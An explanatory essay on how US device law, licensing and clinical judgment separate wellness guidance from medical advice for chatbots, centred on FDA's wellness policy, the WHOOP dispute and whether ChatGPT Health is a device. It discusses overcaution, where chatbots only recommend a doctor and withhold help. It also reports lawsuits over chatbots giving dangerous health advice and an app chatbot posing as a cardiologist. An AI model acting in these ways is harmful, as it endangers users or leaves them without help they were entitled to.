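# The line between wellness guidance and medical advice for conversational AI

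## The question and the terms it needs

People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude many questions about health. Some of the answers are wellness guidance, meaning general suggestions for sleeping better, handling stress or getting more exercise. Others come close to medical advice, which in ordinary speech means a judgment about what is wrong with a particular person or what that person should do about it. US device regulators, state licensing laws and clinicians all draw a line between the two, but they draw it for different purposes and in different places, so a reply that is harmless by one standard can be a serious failure by another.

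Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a bedtime routine. The chatbot suggests getting up at a fixed hour, dimming the lights in the evening and avoiding coffee after lunch. The user asks about screens, then about naps, then mentions being tired no matter how long they sleep. A few turns later, the user says in passing that their partner sometimes hears their breathing stop. Pauses in breathing that a bed partner notices are a well-known sign of sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep. A bedtime routine doesn't treat sleep apnea, and the user would need a sleep test to find out whether they have it.

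The new fact about the user brings the conversation to its clinical shift, the point at which what a user has disclosed calls for assessment by a health professional. The software is the same, and the user still wants to sleep better and has not asked anything that sounds medical.

Several people might care about this exchange for different reasons. An official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, would focus less on the remark than on what the company built and sold the software to do. A member of a state licensing board, which decides who may practice medicine or psychology, would read the chatbot's reply, especially if it named a condition or prescribed a remedy. A clinician would want to know whether the user gets drowsy at the wheel, and the user would want to know whether to worry.

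### Three questions in one phrase

The term "medical advice" conflates three questions: whether the product is a medical device, whether someone is practicing a licensed profession, and whether this person needs clinical care. The answer to the device question is largely the same for everyone who uses the product for the same purpose. The licensing question depends on what someone did or offered to do for another person, and with what credentials. The clinical question depends on one person's situation at the time, and its answer can change between two messages.

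The answer to one question also doesn't determine the answers to the others. If a friend hears about the breathing pauses and urges a visit to the doctor, the person needs care even though the friend is neither a device nor a practitioner. Prescription software for insomnia is still a medical device when it is on the phone of someone who sleeps well. A person who diagnoses strangers for a fee without a license may break the law even if all of them are healthy.

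This is why a disclaimer can be relevant to one question but not another. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, states that it does not intend Claude to diagnose or treat any medical condition. That statement is some evidence of the product's purpose, but it is irrelevant to whether the user with the breathing pauses has sleep apnea.

FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing paper for the agency's advisory committee on digital health, contains most of the terms needed for the device question. US law defines a medical device as an article intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body, unless a statute excludes it. Products that work mainly through chemical action in the body are not devices. Software as a medical device is software that has a medical purpose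 of its own and is not part of a hardware device. An app that analyzes a night's audio for signs of apnea would be an example, but the program that controls a breathing machine would not. Congress has excluded some software from the device definition, including software for encouraging a healthy lifestyle that is unrelated to any disease, and FDA has a separate policy for low-risk wellness products.

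The definition depends on a product's intended use, meaning the purpose that regulators attribute to its maker. The maker's own statement of purpose does not settle the question. FDA looks for objective intent, which it may find in labels, advertising, spoken statements, the product's design or the circumstances of its distribution. Under the relevant regulation, a company's knowledge that people use its product for a purpose it neither labels nor advertises can also count as evidence of intent. A company that publishes weekly counts of its users' health questions shows that it has such knowledge, but how much this should count for a general-purpose chatbot is harder to decide.

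A product can meet the definition and still face no requirements in practice. Enforcement discretion is a regulator's stated choice not to enforce requirements that may legally apply. FDA's examples include software that offers a "skill of the day" to patients with diagnosed psychiatric conditions, for use when their anxiety rises, and software that sends reminders and encouragement to people recovering from addiction. Both serve people who are ill, but FDA does not enforce requirements for either because it considers the risk low. A lack of enforcement is therefore poor evidence that an app is unrelated to illness. FDA acknowledges that the mix of medical devices and wellness apps has confused users, who may not know which is which.

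FDA has reviewed almost none of the generative AI (AI that composes new text) in this market. By November 2025 it had authorized more than 1,200 devices that use AI, none of them for mental health. In September 2026 MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The agency was still seeking comments, until October 19, on a discussion paper about how to handle such devices (FDA, 2026). FDA has therefore not reviewed how well a general chatbot performs when someone talks to it about sleep or stress.

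### What a chatbot consists of

A chatbot is a program through which a person exchanges text or speech with a large language model. The model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how words tend to follow and relate to one another. It generates a reply piece by piece, each a plausible continuation of the text so far. That text normally includes earlier messages, so the model can connect tiredness mentioned in the third message with breathing pauses mentioned in the ninth. But it may not make the connection, and the FDA lists invented content and missing important medical information among the hazards of these systems.

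Developers steer the model partly through a system prompt, which Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes as the overarching instructions Claude receives before any conversation starts. Anthropic's system prompt includes guidance on handling sensitive conversations. Much of the content is mundane, and Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the page where the company publishes these texts, gives the current date and the formatting of computer code as examples. The same page says that updates to these prompts do not apply to the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. A sleep app that runs on the same model may therefore have quite different instructions, or none that mention health.

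A classifier only sorts an input into categories, such as "may concern self-harm" and "does not", and the developer decides what happens next. Claude's users may encounter one without knowing it. When a conversation touches on possible emotional distress, suicidal thoughts or self-harm, a banner with helplines may appear. Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude* explains that a separate detection system, not Claude, triggers the banner. A remark about breathing that stops at night fits none of those topics, so unless the developer has built another detector, the response in the apnea case depends entirely on the model and its instructions.

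### How many people ask

The largest counts come from OpenAI. Its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT health-related questions in July 2026. The January figure was 230 million, which OpenAI obtained by analyzing conversations stripped of identifying details, according to Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* gave another January estimate, that more than 40 million people a day ask about healthcare and that the subject accounts for over 5% of all messages.

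The growth is probably real, but the categories are loose. The January count covered "health- and wellness-related" questions and the July count covered "health-related" ones. Neither count separates wellness requests, such as one for a bedtime routine, from medical questions, such as one about breathing pauses.

Earlier in 2026 OpenAI gave a limited group of users a dedicated space for health inside ChatGPT. More than 70% of their health conversations took place outside it, because the questions came up while they were doing something else, such as planning meals. A safeguard that worked only inside the health space would have missed most of these conversations. The person typing may also not be the patient. In the apnea example, the partner could easily have written the message. OpenAI estimated that US users sent more than 40 million messages a week in October 2026 about healthcare for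 someone else, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities*.

Surveys give smaller numbers and more detail about motives. KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, polled 1,343 US adults in February and March and found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year, with 29% using it for physical health and 16% for mental health. Among adults under 30, the mental health figure was 28%. Only some of this use looks like wellness. Eleven percent of all adults had asked for advice or coping skills for mental health issues, and 9% had talked through personal concerns as they might with a companion. But 16% had used AI to help decide whether to seek medical care for a physical problem, which is the decision facing the user with the breathing pauses.

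Use is also becoming more regular. In a second poll, from May 2026, KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. A Pew Research Center survey cited by PBS News found that about two in ten adults get health information from chatbots at least sometimes, compared with about 85% who get it from health care providers. Pew's figure for chatbots is lower, which is unsurprising because Pew asked a different question some months earlier. None of these polls covers sleep separately.

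### What an error costs in each direction

Any system for detecting the clinical shift will miss some true cases and flag some non-cases. Two standard measures describe these errors. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a detector catches, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. As an invented example, suppose that 50 of every 1,000 conversations about sleep call for professional assessment, and that a detector has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% each. It catches 45 of the 50 and misses 5. It also flags 95 of the 950 conversations that don't call for assessment, so about two-thirds of its alarms are false. Setting the detector to flag more readily would catch some of the 5 missed cases but add to the 95 false alarms.

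Missed illness is the more obvious harm. In July 2026 a Florida man, Scott Winters, sued OpenAI over months of conversations about dizziness and unstable blood pressure. The complaint, as summarized by Quartz (2026), alleges that the chatbot told him to stay home and rest in a recliner, and said that only eight to ten more episodes would justify professional attention. It also alleges that he then had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, which a physician later attributed partly to the long inactivity. OpenAI's spokesperson answered that ChatGPT is not designed to replace a healthcare provider, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* (2026). The suit accuses the company of practicing medicine without a license, as CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reported, but the injury it describes is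 clinical regardless of how a court rules on licensing.

Some people may mention a sleep problem only to a chatbot. In a survey by the American Academy of Sleep Medicine, 45% of US adults said they never discuss sleep quality with their doctor. HealthDay's *Missing From Most Doctor-Patient Talks* (2026) quotes the academy's spokesperson, Indira Gurubhagavatula, who says insomnia and sleep apnea are underdiagnosed because the conversation never starts. If a user makes the remark about breathing only in a chat about bedtimes, a reply that ignores it may miss the only chance anyone had to act on it.

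A system can also recognize a medical problem and then go too far by offering treatment that no professional has reviewed. *Using an AI chatbot for therapy or health advice?* (Santhanam, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who poisoned himself and became psychotic after replacing table salt with sodium bromide, a toxic compound, at ChatGPT's suggestion. The conversation was about diet, which is clearly a wellness subject. Drug doses raise the same problem more starkly. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* covers a wrongful death suit over an overdose, in which a family alleges that ChatGPT recommended increasingly dangerous amounts and combinations of drugs.

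The opposite error is needless alarm, which can make sleep worse because worry keeps people awake. In another American Academy of Sleep Medicine survey, reported in *Sleep tracking and sleepmaxxing change bedtime behaviors*, 76% of adults said they had lost sleep over worries about sleep problems. Needless referrals also use up appointments. The Academy counts 5,900 board-certified sleep physicians in the United States, where about 30.5% of the roughly 270 million adults sleep less than seven hours. That is about 14,000 short sleepers for each specialist. Most of them presumably don't need a specialist, and if a chatbot referred them all, people whose breathing stops during sleep would wait longer to see one.

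An overly cautious chatbot can also withhold help by declining to discuss a problem and only recommending a doctor. KFF found that 19% of people who had used AI for health gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% cited the lack of a regular provider or an available appointment. Of those who had asked about mental health, 42% went on to see a mental health professional, though some of the others may not have needed to. But if a person cannot get an appointment this month, a chatbot that only recommends a doctor leaves them without the advice about bedtimes or any substitute for it.

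## What "general wellness" means in US device law

The legal definition of a medical device covers articles intended to affect a function of the body. Sleep is a bodily function, so the definition, read literally, could cover almost any sleep product. But FDA does not apply its device requirements to most sleep and stress software. Congress removed some of this software from the definition in 2016, and FDA has chosen not to enforce the law against much of the rest.

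### What Congress excluded

The exclusion is section 520(o)(1)(B) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added through the 21st Century Cures Act. A software function is not a device if its maker intends it "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and it is unrelated to diagnosing, curing, mitigating, preventing or treating a disease or condition. An app that encourages people to go to bed early promotes a healthy lifestyle, but if the company sells it as a remedy for depression, the exclusion doesn't apply.

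FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) explains how the agency interprets this clause. The exclusion covers software but not hardware, so a wristband or a sleep mask doesn't qualify. It applies to each function separately, so one sleep app can include a bedtime reminder that isn't a device and an apnea detector that is. FDA can bring an excluded function back into the device definition if it finds that serious harm to health is reasonably likely and follows the procedure in the statute.

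The Cures Act also requires FDA to report every two years on the risks and benefits of the excluded software, including wellness software, even though the agency cannot ordinarily regulate that software as a device. In July 2026, FDA requested evidence for the next report on topics such as escalation pathways and overreliance, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims (2026).

### FDA's two factors and three questions

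FDA had a wellness policy before Congress acted, and has revised it twice since. The current version, *General Wellness* (2026), is guidance dated January 6, 2026, which means it describes FDA's current thinking but binds neither FDA nor companies. It defines a general wellness product as one that its maker intends only for general wellness use and that poses a low risk to the safety of users and other people. FDA does not intend to examine whether such a product is a device or, if it is, whether it complies with the device requirements. FDA also says that being covered by the policy does not show that a product is safe or that it works.

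FDA accepts two categories of wellness claim. Claims in the first concern general health and mention no disease. The agency lists seven subjects, including stress management and sleep management, and gives tracking sleep trends as an example. Claims in the second mention a chronic disease, but only to say that healthy habits may lower the risk of it or help someone live with it. Experts must generally accept that link, and FDA looks for evidence of their acceptance in peer-reviewed publications or official statements from professional bodies such as the American Heart Association.

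A company can check its product with three questions, which FDA numbers A1 to A3. A1 is whether all the product's claims concern general health without referring to a disease. If an app's maker promises only to help users "manage stress", the answer is yes, and the maker goes straight to A3, which is about risk. If the maker instead promises to help treat an anxiety disorder, the answer is no, and the app has to pass A2. To pass, healthy habits must have a well-accepted role in the disease, and the maker must claim that the product either "may help to reduce the risk of" the condition or "may help living well with" it. A promise of treatment is neither of these claims, so the app falls outside the policy.

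One of FDA's examples is software that records when a person sleeps, works and exercises. Its maker claims that tracking these habits, combined with an otherwise healthy lifestyle, "may help living well with anxiety." This passes A2, but the same software would fail if the company advertised it as a treatment for anxiety. FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator*, an online version of the test, treats any wording other than the two set phrases as beyond the policy. This makes the test fairly easy to apply to an advertisement but awkward to apply to a conversation, where people rarely use those phrases. Anxiety is also both an everyday feeling and part of the name of several disorders, and FDA does not explain whether a promise to help users "feel less anxious" counts as a claim about the feeling or about a disorder.

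Under A3, a product is not low risk if it pierces the skin or mucous membranes, is an implant, or uses technology that could endanger people without specific regulatory controls. FDA's examples of risky products are all physical, such as sunlamps, lasers and electrical stimulation of the nervous system. A text chatbot has none of these features, but it can harm people with wrong information, and FDA has been inconsistent about whether that makes a product risky. In the guidance, FDA acknowledges that a workout tracker may be inaccurate but considers it low risk because it makes no disease claims. Six months earlier, in a dispute over a fitness band, the agency had treated inaccurate readings as a serious danger.

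### Excluded software and software that FDA leaves alone

The two categories of claim usually lead to the same practical result, but the legal status of the software differs. Under FDA's 2019 interpretation, software with only first-category claims is not a device. Software with second-category claims is not covered by the exclusion, because lowering the risk of a disease or helping someone live with it relates to prevention or mitigation. Such software may be a device, but FDA declines to enforce the requirements that would apply.

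The distinction matters because changing the exclusion would take an act of Congress, while FDA can revise its enforcement policy on its own. Boubker (2026) pointed out in *Digital Health Policy* that the January 2026 revision took effect immediately, without a period for public comment. That revision loosened the rules for some products, but a later one could tighten them.

FDA also does not intend to enforce device requirements for some software that fails the wellness test. Under its *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022), this includes functions that help patients manage their own condition without suggesting specific treatments. The "skill of the day" for people with diagnosed anxiety falls in this group because software for psychiatric patients is hard to describe as wellness-only. Coaching software also qualifies if it supplements professional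 care, meaning that patients can use it safely without active supervision and its maker does not intend it to replace or discourage treatment for serious conditions.

Other examples in the 2022 policy are closer to a health chatbot. FDA does not intend to enforce requirements for software that uses a checklist of common symptoms to list possible conditions and advise when to consult a professional, or for a symptom questionnaire that recommends a type of health care facility. So naming a disease doesn't automatically lead FDA to enforce its requirements. But the agency does regulate software that analyzes a patient's information and gives that patient a diagnosis or treatment recommendation. A list of possible conditions may look quite similar to a diagnosis, especially if it has only one entry.

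| What the maker intends the software to do | Status |
|---|---|
| Help users manage stress, or help healthy people track their normal sleep | Not a device |
| Track sleep, work and exercise, which "may help living well with anxiety" | May be a device, but the general wellness policy spares it |
| Offer a "skill of the day" to people with a diagnosed anxiety disorder | May be a device, but the device software policy spares it |
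| Treat an anxiety disorder | Outside the general wellness policy, and probably a regulated device |
| Measure movement during sleep to diagnose sleep apnea | A device that FDA regulates |

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, software that only promotes general health falls outside the device definition, but hardware with the same purpose depends on the FDA's enforcement discretion.

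### The WHOOP dispute and the 2026 additions

Most of what FDA added in January 2026 concerns sensors, and the background is a dispute with WHOOP, which makes screenless fitness bands, over a feature called Blood Pressure Insights. After the user calibrates it once with an ordinary cuff, the feature estimates blood pressure each morning from heart rate, heart rate variability and blood flow during sleep, according to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*. WHOOP considered this a wellness feature and relied on the exclusion in section 520(o)(1)(B).

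FDA disagreed, arguing in its *Warning Letter* (2025), dated July 14, that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the company says about it. FDA had already cleared other blood pressure products as devices even though their labels did not mention diagnosis. In the agency's view, WHOOP's disclaimers did not outweigh the feature's design, and FDA had evidence that people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension. The agency also pointed to the company's phrase "medical-grade" and to a gauge that showed readings in green, yellow and orange.

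WHOOP had written that higher blood pressure may indicate poor sleep. FDA objected that the feature would suggest to users that high blood pressure was causing their poor sleep, and gave this as a reason the feature did not merely encourage a healthy lifestyle. The agency also argued that the feature would not be low risk even if its purpose were wellness, because a falsely low reading could reassure someone with hypertension and delay treatment.

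WHOOP kept the feature running, as Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported in August. Less than five months later, the new guidance included an example that closely resembles the band: a wrist-worn product that reports hours slept, sleep quality, pulse rate and blood pressure. FDA now considers such a product low-risk general wellness if the company has validated the blood pressure values and makes no claims that imply medical use. Although the statute had not changed, FDA abandoned both main arguments of its letter, that a blood pressure estimate on its own implies a diagnostic purpose and that it implies a high risk.

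The new text sets conditions for products that estimate bodily measurements with noninvasive sensors. They must meet the usual low-risk criteria, and their makers must not intend them to diagnose or treat disease or to replace FDA-authorized devices. The products must not prompt or guide specific clinical action, and makers must have validated any displayed values that resemble clinical ones. Within these limits, a product may display trends and ranges and relate them to sleep, stress or recovery, which seems to allow some of the commentary that FDA criticized in WHOOP's case.

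FDA then lists five features that disqualify a product if they appear in its labeling, advertising, user interface or functionality:

- references to specific diseases, clinical conditions or diagnostic thresholds
- alerts or prompts that recommend or require specific clinical action
- treatment guidance meant to inform or direct medical management
- claims of clinical accuracy or medical grade, or claims that the product can replace an authorized device
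- a stated purpose of diagnosing, screening for, monitoring or managing a disease

When a result falls outside the range appropriate for wellness use, a wellness product may still tell the user that seeing a health professional could be helpful. The notice must not name a disease, call the result abnormal or diagnostic, or include clinical thresholds or treatment recommendations. The product also must not provide ongoing alerts for managing a disease.

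At a February 2026 town hall for industry, FDA official Aneesh Deoras gave the example of a resting heart rate above 100 beats per minute, a clinical threshold for tachycardia (a fast heart rate). According to FDA's transcript, the notice may appear when the user crosses that threshold, but it should not mention the number or the condition. It can say that the user's heart rate was high over the past few days and suggest checking with a doctor if that is unexpected. It should not use colors or sounds that mark the reading as abnormal, which would presumably rule out a gauge like WHOOP's if its colors worked that way.

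The dispute ended on June 17, 2026. FDA's *Closeout Letter* (2026) states that the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for the feature "as modified", citing both WHOOP's changes and the new guidance. The letter does not describe the changes. It does not say that the feature falls outside the device definition, so WHOOP's legal argument remains unresolved. Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* (2026), a law firm's analysis, predicted frustration among companies that had gone through formal review. One such company, Aktiia, had obtained clearance for a cuffless blood pressure monitor in the same month that WHOOP received its warning.

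### Whether a wellness product may name a disease

The 2026 guidance appears to contradict itself. Under the second category of claims, a maker can say that its product may help people live well with anxiety or lower their risk of type 2 diabetes. A page later, the guidance disqualifies products for referring to specific diseases. If that rule applies to every wellness product, nothing can qualify under the second category, and question A2 has no purpose.

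FDA probably meant the five features to apply only to products with sensors. They come directly after the passage on sensing, and *Refresh on General Wellness* (Roberts and Deoras, 2026), the slide deck for the town hall, lists them under a heading about noninvasive sensing products. The same slide makes an exception for disease references that meet the second category, which does not appear in the guidance itself. Henry Roberts, the other FDA presenter, also told the audience that the basic tenets of the policy had not changed. He would be unlikely to say that if the agency had just abolished half of the permitted claims.

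The guidance's wording still gives some support to the broader reading. The sentence that introduces the five features begins with "Products", with no qualifier. Its position is weak evidence against that reading, because the rule on notices comes right after it and, by Deoras's account, is not limited to sensing products. When asked whether wellness products can refer to diseases, Deoras said they can, but that such products "do not perform non-invasive sensing of physiologic parameters". If that is right, the exception on his slide seems to apply to nothing. For example, a wristband that tracks sleep and claims to help lower the risk of diabetes would be acceptable under the slide but doubtful under his answer.

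Both the slide and the answer indicate that a chatbot that only exchanges text may mention a disease in one of the two approved phrases. The narrower reading is therefore probably right, although neither a slide nor a spoken answer has even the limited status of guidance. That reading doesn't help a chatbot that gives treatment guidance or screens for disease, because such a product has more than a wellness purpose and fails the first factor with or without a sensor.

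### Five sentences about sleep

The Congressional Research Service notes that the updated guidance does not specifically address AI products and that questions remain about generative AI. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, FDA's 2026 discussion paper, proposes no policy change. Applying the wellness test to a chatbot therefore requires some guesswork. FDA classifies products by their intended use, and a single reply is at most evidence of that use. The results below assume a text-only sleep chatbot whose maker advertises it for wellness and designs it to produce replies like these.

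*"A regular wake-up time and a dark room may help you sleep through the night."* This reply concerns sleep management and mentions no disease, so the answer to A1 is yes and the software is not a device. That conclusion requires only one inference, that a reply counts in the same way as an advertising claim. Covington's *FDA Issues COVID-19 Policy for Certain Digital Health Solutions* (2020), a law firm's summary of a pandemic-era policy, provides an older precedent for the wording by including sleeping through the night among the claims that FDA treated as general wellness.

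*"Good sleep habits, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help you in living well with anxiety."* This follows FDA's example of the sleep and exercise tracker but changes the set phrase slightly to address one person. It probably passes A2, which would make the chatbot software that may be a device but that FDA does not regulate as one. That result depends on the inferences that FDA would tolerate the change in wording and that the ban on disease references applies only to sensing products.

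The sentence "This four-week program will treat your insomnia" fails A1 because it refers to a condition, and A2 because it promises treatment. The guidance does not mention insomnia, but FDA rejects claims to treat an anxiety disorder, so this result is fairly secure. A disclaimer at the bottom of the screen would probably not help, because FDA gave little weight to WHOOP's.

A chatbot might tell a user, "You have slept badly for several weeks, so it may be helpful to see a doctor." This names no disease, gives no clinical threshold and does not call anything abnormal, so it appears to satisfy the rule on notices. However, the rule covers outputs that fall outside a wellness range, and the chatbot has only the user's description, not a measurement. Treating the description like a measurement is a modest inference.

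*"Pauses in breathing can be a sign of sleep apnea, so ask your doctor about a sleep test."* This fails the rule on notices because it names a disease, and probably also because it recommends a specific clinical action. Beyond that, how it would be regulated is almost entirely inference, and the FDA policy on device software supports at least three answers. Software that helps patients ask their doctor appropriate questions about a concern is not a device. Software that turns a symptom checklist into possible conditions and advice about seeing a professional may be a device, but FDA chooses not to regulate it. Software that gives a patient-specific diagnosis is a device that FDA regulates. The sentence partly resembles all three. A company that wants to stay safely within the wellness policy has a reason to leave out "sleep apnea", even though those words would help the user explain the problem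 to a doctor.

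## Whether a chatbot that answers anything is a medical device

A sleep chatbot advertised for wellness has at least one stated purpose for FDA to assess. ChatGPT and Claude are harder to classify because their makers promise help with almost anything. A person can ask the same program for a cover letter, a bedtime routine and an explanation of why a partner's breathing stops at night. FDA does not currently regulate such products, and MedTech Dive describes commercial chatbots as outside the agency's purview. Critics argue that existing law already covers at least some of them and that FDA has not applied it.

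### The argument from intended use

The critics' argument has four premises:

1. Software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease and no statute excludes it.
2. Regulators judge the maker's intent objectively, from the product's design and promotion as well as from the maker's stated purpose.
3. Some companies design and promote chatbots to interpret a person's symptoms, test results or medical records.
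4. Interpreting one person's symptoms or results amounts to diagnosing that person or guiding their treatment.

If all four are true, those chatbots are devices, whatever their makers call them.

The first premise restates the statute. The second is the objective test of intent in a federal regulation, 21 CFR 801.4, which eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021) reproduces. The regulation defines "intended uses" only for a few other rules, mostly on labeling, but FDA's 2025 briefing paper cites it as the standard for deciding whether a product is a device. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the third and fourth premises, and the answer differs from product to product.

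The app Health Tracker: BP Monitor is an easy case. Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025) examined it in *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, when it had an estimated five million or more downloads. Its chatbot, AI Doctor, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 model, presents itself as a cardiologist or another specialist, and suggests diagnoses and treatment plans. When a tester described chest pain, shortness of breath, anxiety and nausea after a long flight, the chatbot suggested jet lag and recommended sleep, fluids and light exercise, although the symptoms could have indicated a pulmonary embolism. The app shows a disclaimer when a user first opens it, but Freyer and colleagues concluded that it qualifies as a medical device because its developer claims a medical purpose for it.

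The device is the product that a developer built around GPT-4, and GPT-4 itself need not be one. OpenAI also offered GPT-4 through ChatGPT, but two products can share a model and still differ in legal status, so each product needs its own argument.

### ChatGPT Health

ChatGPT Health, the dedicated health space inside ChatGPT, is a harder case. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), the launch announcement from January, describes it as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and as a support for medical care, not a replacement. The same announcement invites users to connect their medical records and their Apple Health data, which include sleep patterns. ChatGPT can then help them understand recent test results, prepare for appointments and plan their diet and exercise. OpenAI adds that physicians helped shape how urgently the model encourages people to follow up with a clinician.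 Some of the marketing showed users asking for ways to relieve symptoms, according to Information Age's *Would you trust ChatGPT with your medical data?*

*Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, a May 2026 essay by Quincy Martin and Alex Peile for Harvard's Petrie-Flom health law center, applies the intended-use argument to ChatGPT Health. Martin and Peile expect people to use it to avoid the time and expense of seeing a doctor about a lingering cough or a worrying blemish. They argue that if OpenAI has built no guardrails against this, the omission is an intentional design feature and therefore evidence of intended use. They conclude that the FDA should be obligated to act.

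This puts too much weight on what is missing. A product can permit a use without being designed for it, as a paper notebook permits its owner to log seizures. Martin and Peile also point to advertisements that mention no safeguards against misuse, whereas OpenAI's announcement describes tests of whether the model escalates appropriately. But those tests don't help OpenAI much on the device question, because a company that trains its model on how urgently to send people to a clinician has designed it, to some extent, to judge how serious their problems are.

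The features that OpenAI did build are stronger evidence that the chatbot is a medical device. Suppose a user connects sleep data and medical records to ChatGPT Health and asks why they are always tired. If it combines the two and replies that sleep apnea is the likely cause, it has analyzed a patient's information and given them something close to a diagnosis, which FDA regulates under its 2022 policy on device software. The evidence that OpenAI intends such replies is circumstantial but fairly good, since the company built the medical records connection to tailor answers to the individual. Explaining what a cholesterol number means is closer to education. Advice about when to see a professional may fall under FDA's enforcement discretion.

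ChatGPT Health therefore probably has at least one function that meets the device definition. Martin and Peile are right that a wellness function elsewhere in the product would not change that. But it doesn't follow that FDA must regulate every function of the product, or ordinary ChatGPT.

Regulating only the health space would also have a limited effect. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik (2026) point out in *Emerging shadow health systems* that both versions of ChatGPT use the same underlying model. Early users of the health space also had most of their health conversations elsewhere in ChatGPT. A user could get the same reply about apnea from a regulated product and an unregulated one without leaving the app.

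### Objections to the argument

Some device lawyers doubt that a general-purpose product can have a medical intended use. In Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Poses New Regulatory Questions for FDA, Medical Industry* (2023), the attorney Jesse Atkins could not imagine FDA ever regulating ChatGPT itself, because the technology is not meant for medicine. In the same article, Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, compared chatbots with the genetic tests that 23andMe sold directly to consumers. FDA decided that it had authority over those tests, and Sharkey agreed, although some people had argued that they were only an information service.

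The comparison is less useful for ordinary ChatGPT than for a health product, because FDA was dealing with tests that told customers about their own bodies, and most uses of ChatGPT don't involve anyone's body. Sharkey was also firmest about a narrower claim, that FDA can regulate language models that companies incorporate into medical devices or drugs. But Atkins's objection has limits too, since Atkins accepted that FDA could oversee a similar product if a company sold it to clinicians for diagnosis or treatment decisions. Being general-purpose no longer protects a technology from FDA oversight once its maker gives it a medical purpose, and OpenAI came closer to doing that with ChatGPT Health than with ChatGPT.

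Like WHOOP's disclaimer, OpenAI's isn't decisive, because FDA weighs it against the rest of the evidence. It is quite credible for ordinary ChatGPT but less so for a product that has "Health" in its name and draws on medical records. The promise to support doctors and not replace them isn't decisive either, since a home test for sleep apnea supports a doctor's care and is still a medical device.

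A more technical objection is that OpenAI's knowledge that people use ChatGPT for health does not prove that it intends this use. *The FDA's Intended Use Regulations Should Not Restrict Actions* (2022), written for the Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, says that under the current regulation such knowledge is not enough on its own, though it accepts that FDA may consider it alongside other evidence.

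The regulation is narrower than this summary suggests. The protection applies to a device that FDA has approved, cleared or otherwise authorized, or that is exempt from premarket notification. Even then, it covers only knowledge that health care providers are prescribing or using the device for an unapproved purpose. It would typically benefit a company with a cleared device that doctors have started using for something else. ChatGPT has no clearance, and most people asking it about their sleep are not health care providers, so the protection probably doesn't apply.

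Knowing how a product is used may still not be enough to prove intent. Under the regulation, known use *may* show intent. If it always did, search engines and medical encyclopedias would be devices too, because their publishers know why people look up symptoms. FDA would presumably also want evidence from design or promotion.

The last objection is that FDA's own leadership has said it has no interest in regulating chatbots. In January 2026 Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said of services that simply provide information, such as ChatGPT or Google, "We're not going to outrun that lion," according to Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*. He added that FDA would not shut such a service down over one inaccurate result. His remarks are decent evidence of how FDA intended to use its resources, but weak evidence about the law. Makary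 also assumed that ChatGPT only provides information, which is the point in dispute for ChatGPT Health.

Such statements can also become outdated quickly. In 2023 an earlier commissioner, Robert Califf, said of large language models that "it's got to be regulated". Makary resigned in May 2026. In July, *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, had disowned some policies that Makary had announced in medical journals. Those policies concerned drug development rather than chatbots, but a remark to the press is no more official than a journal article. Diamantas then resigned, effective December 4, and the health department named Sara Brenner as the next acting commissioner (Bascom and Cooper, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*, 2026).

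### Advice to doctors and advice to patients

The 21st Century Cures Act also excludes from the device definition some clinical decision support, which is software that helps a professional make decisions about a patient. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) lists the four conditions for the exclusion. The software must not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic equipment. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's history or published guidelines. Its purpose must be to support or give recommendations to a health care provider about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The provider must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently.

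A text chatbot can often meet the first two conditions, but it fails the third whenever its maker intends the recommendation for a patient. Software that tells a doctor, "This patient's partner reports pauses in breathing, so consider a sleep test," and cites the relevant guideline could qualify for the exclusion, but a chatbot that gives the same recommendation and citation directly to the patient cannot. The fourth condition suggests a reason for the difference. A doctor can compare the recommendation with the guideline and with everything else in the patient's record, whereas most patients have neither the training nor the record.

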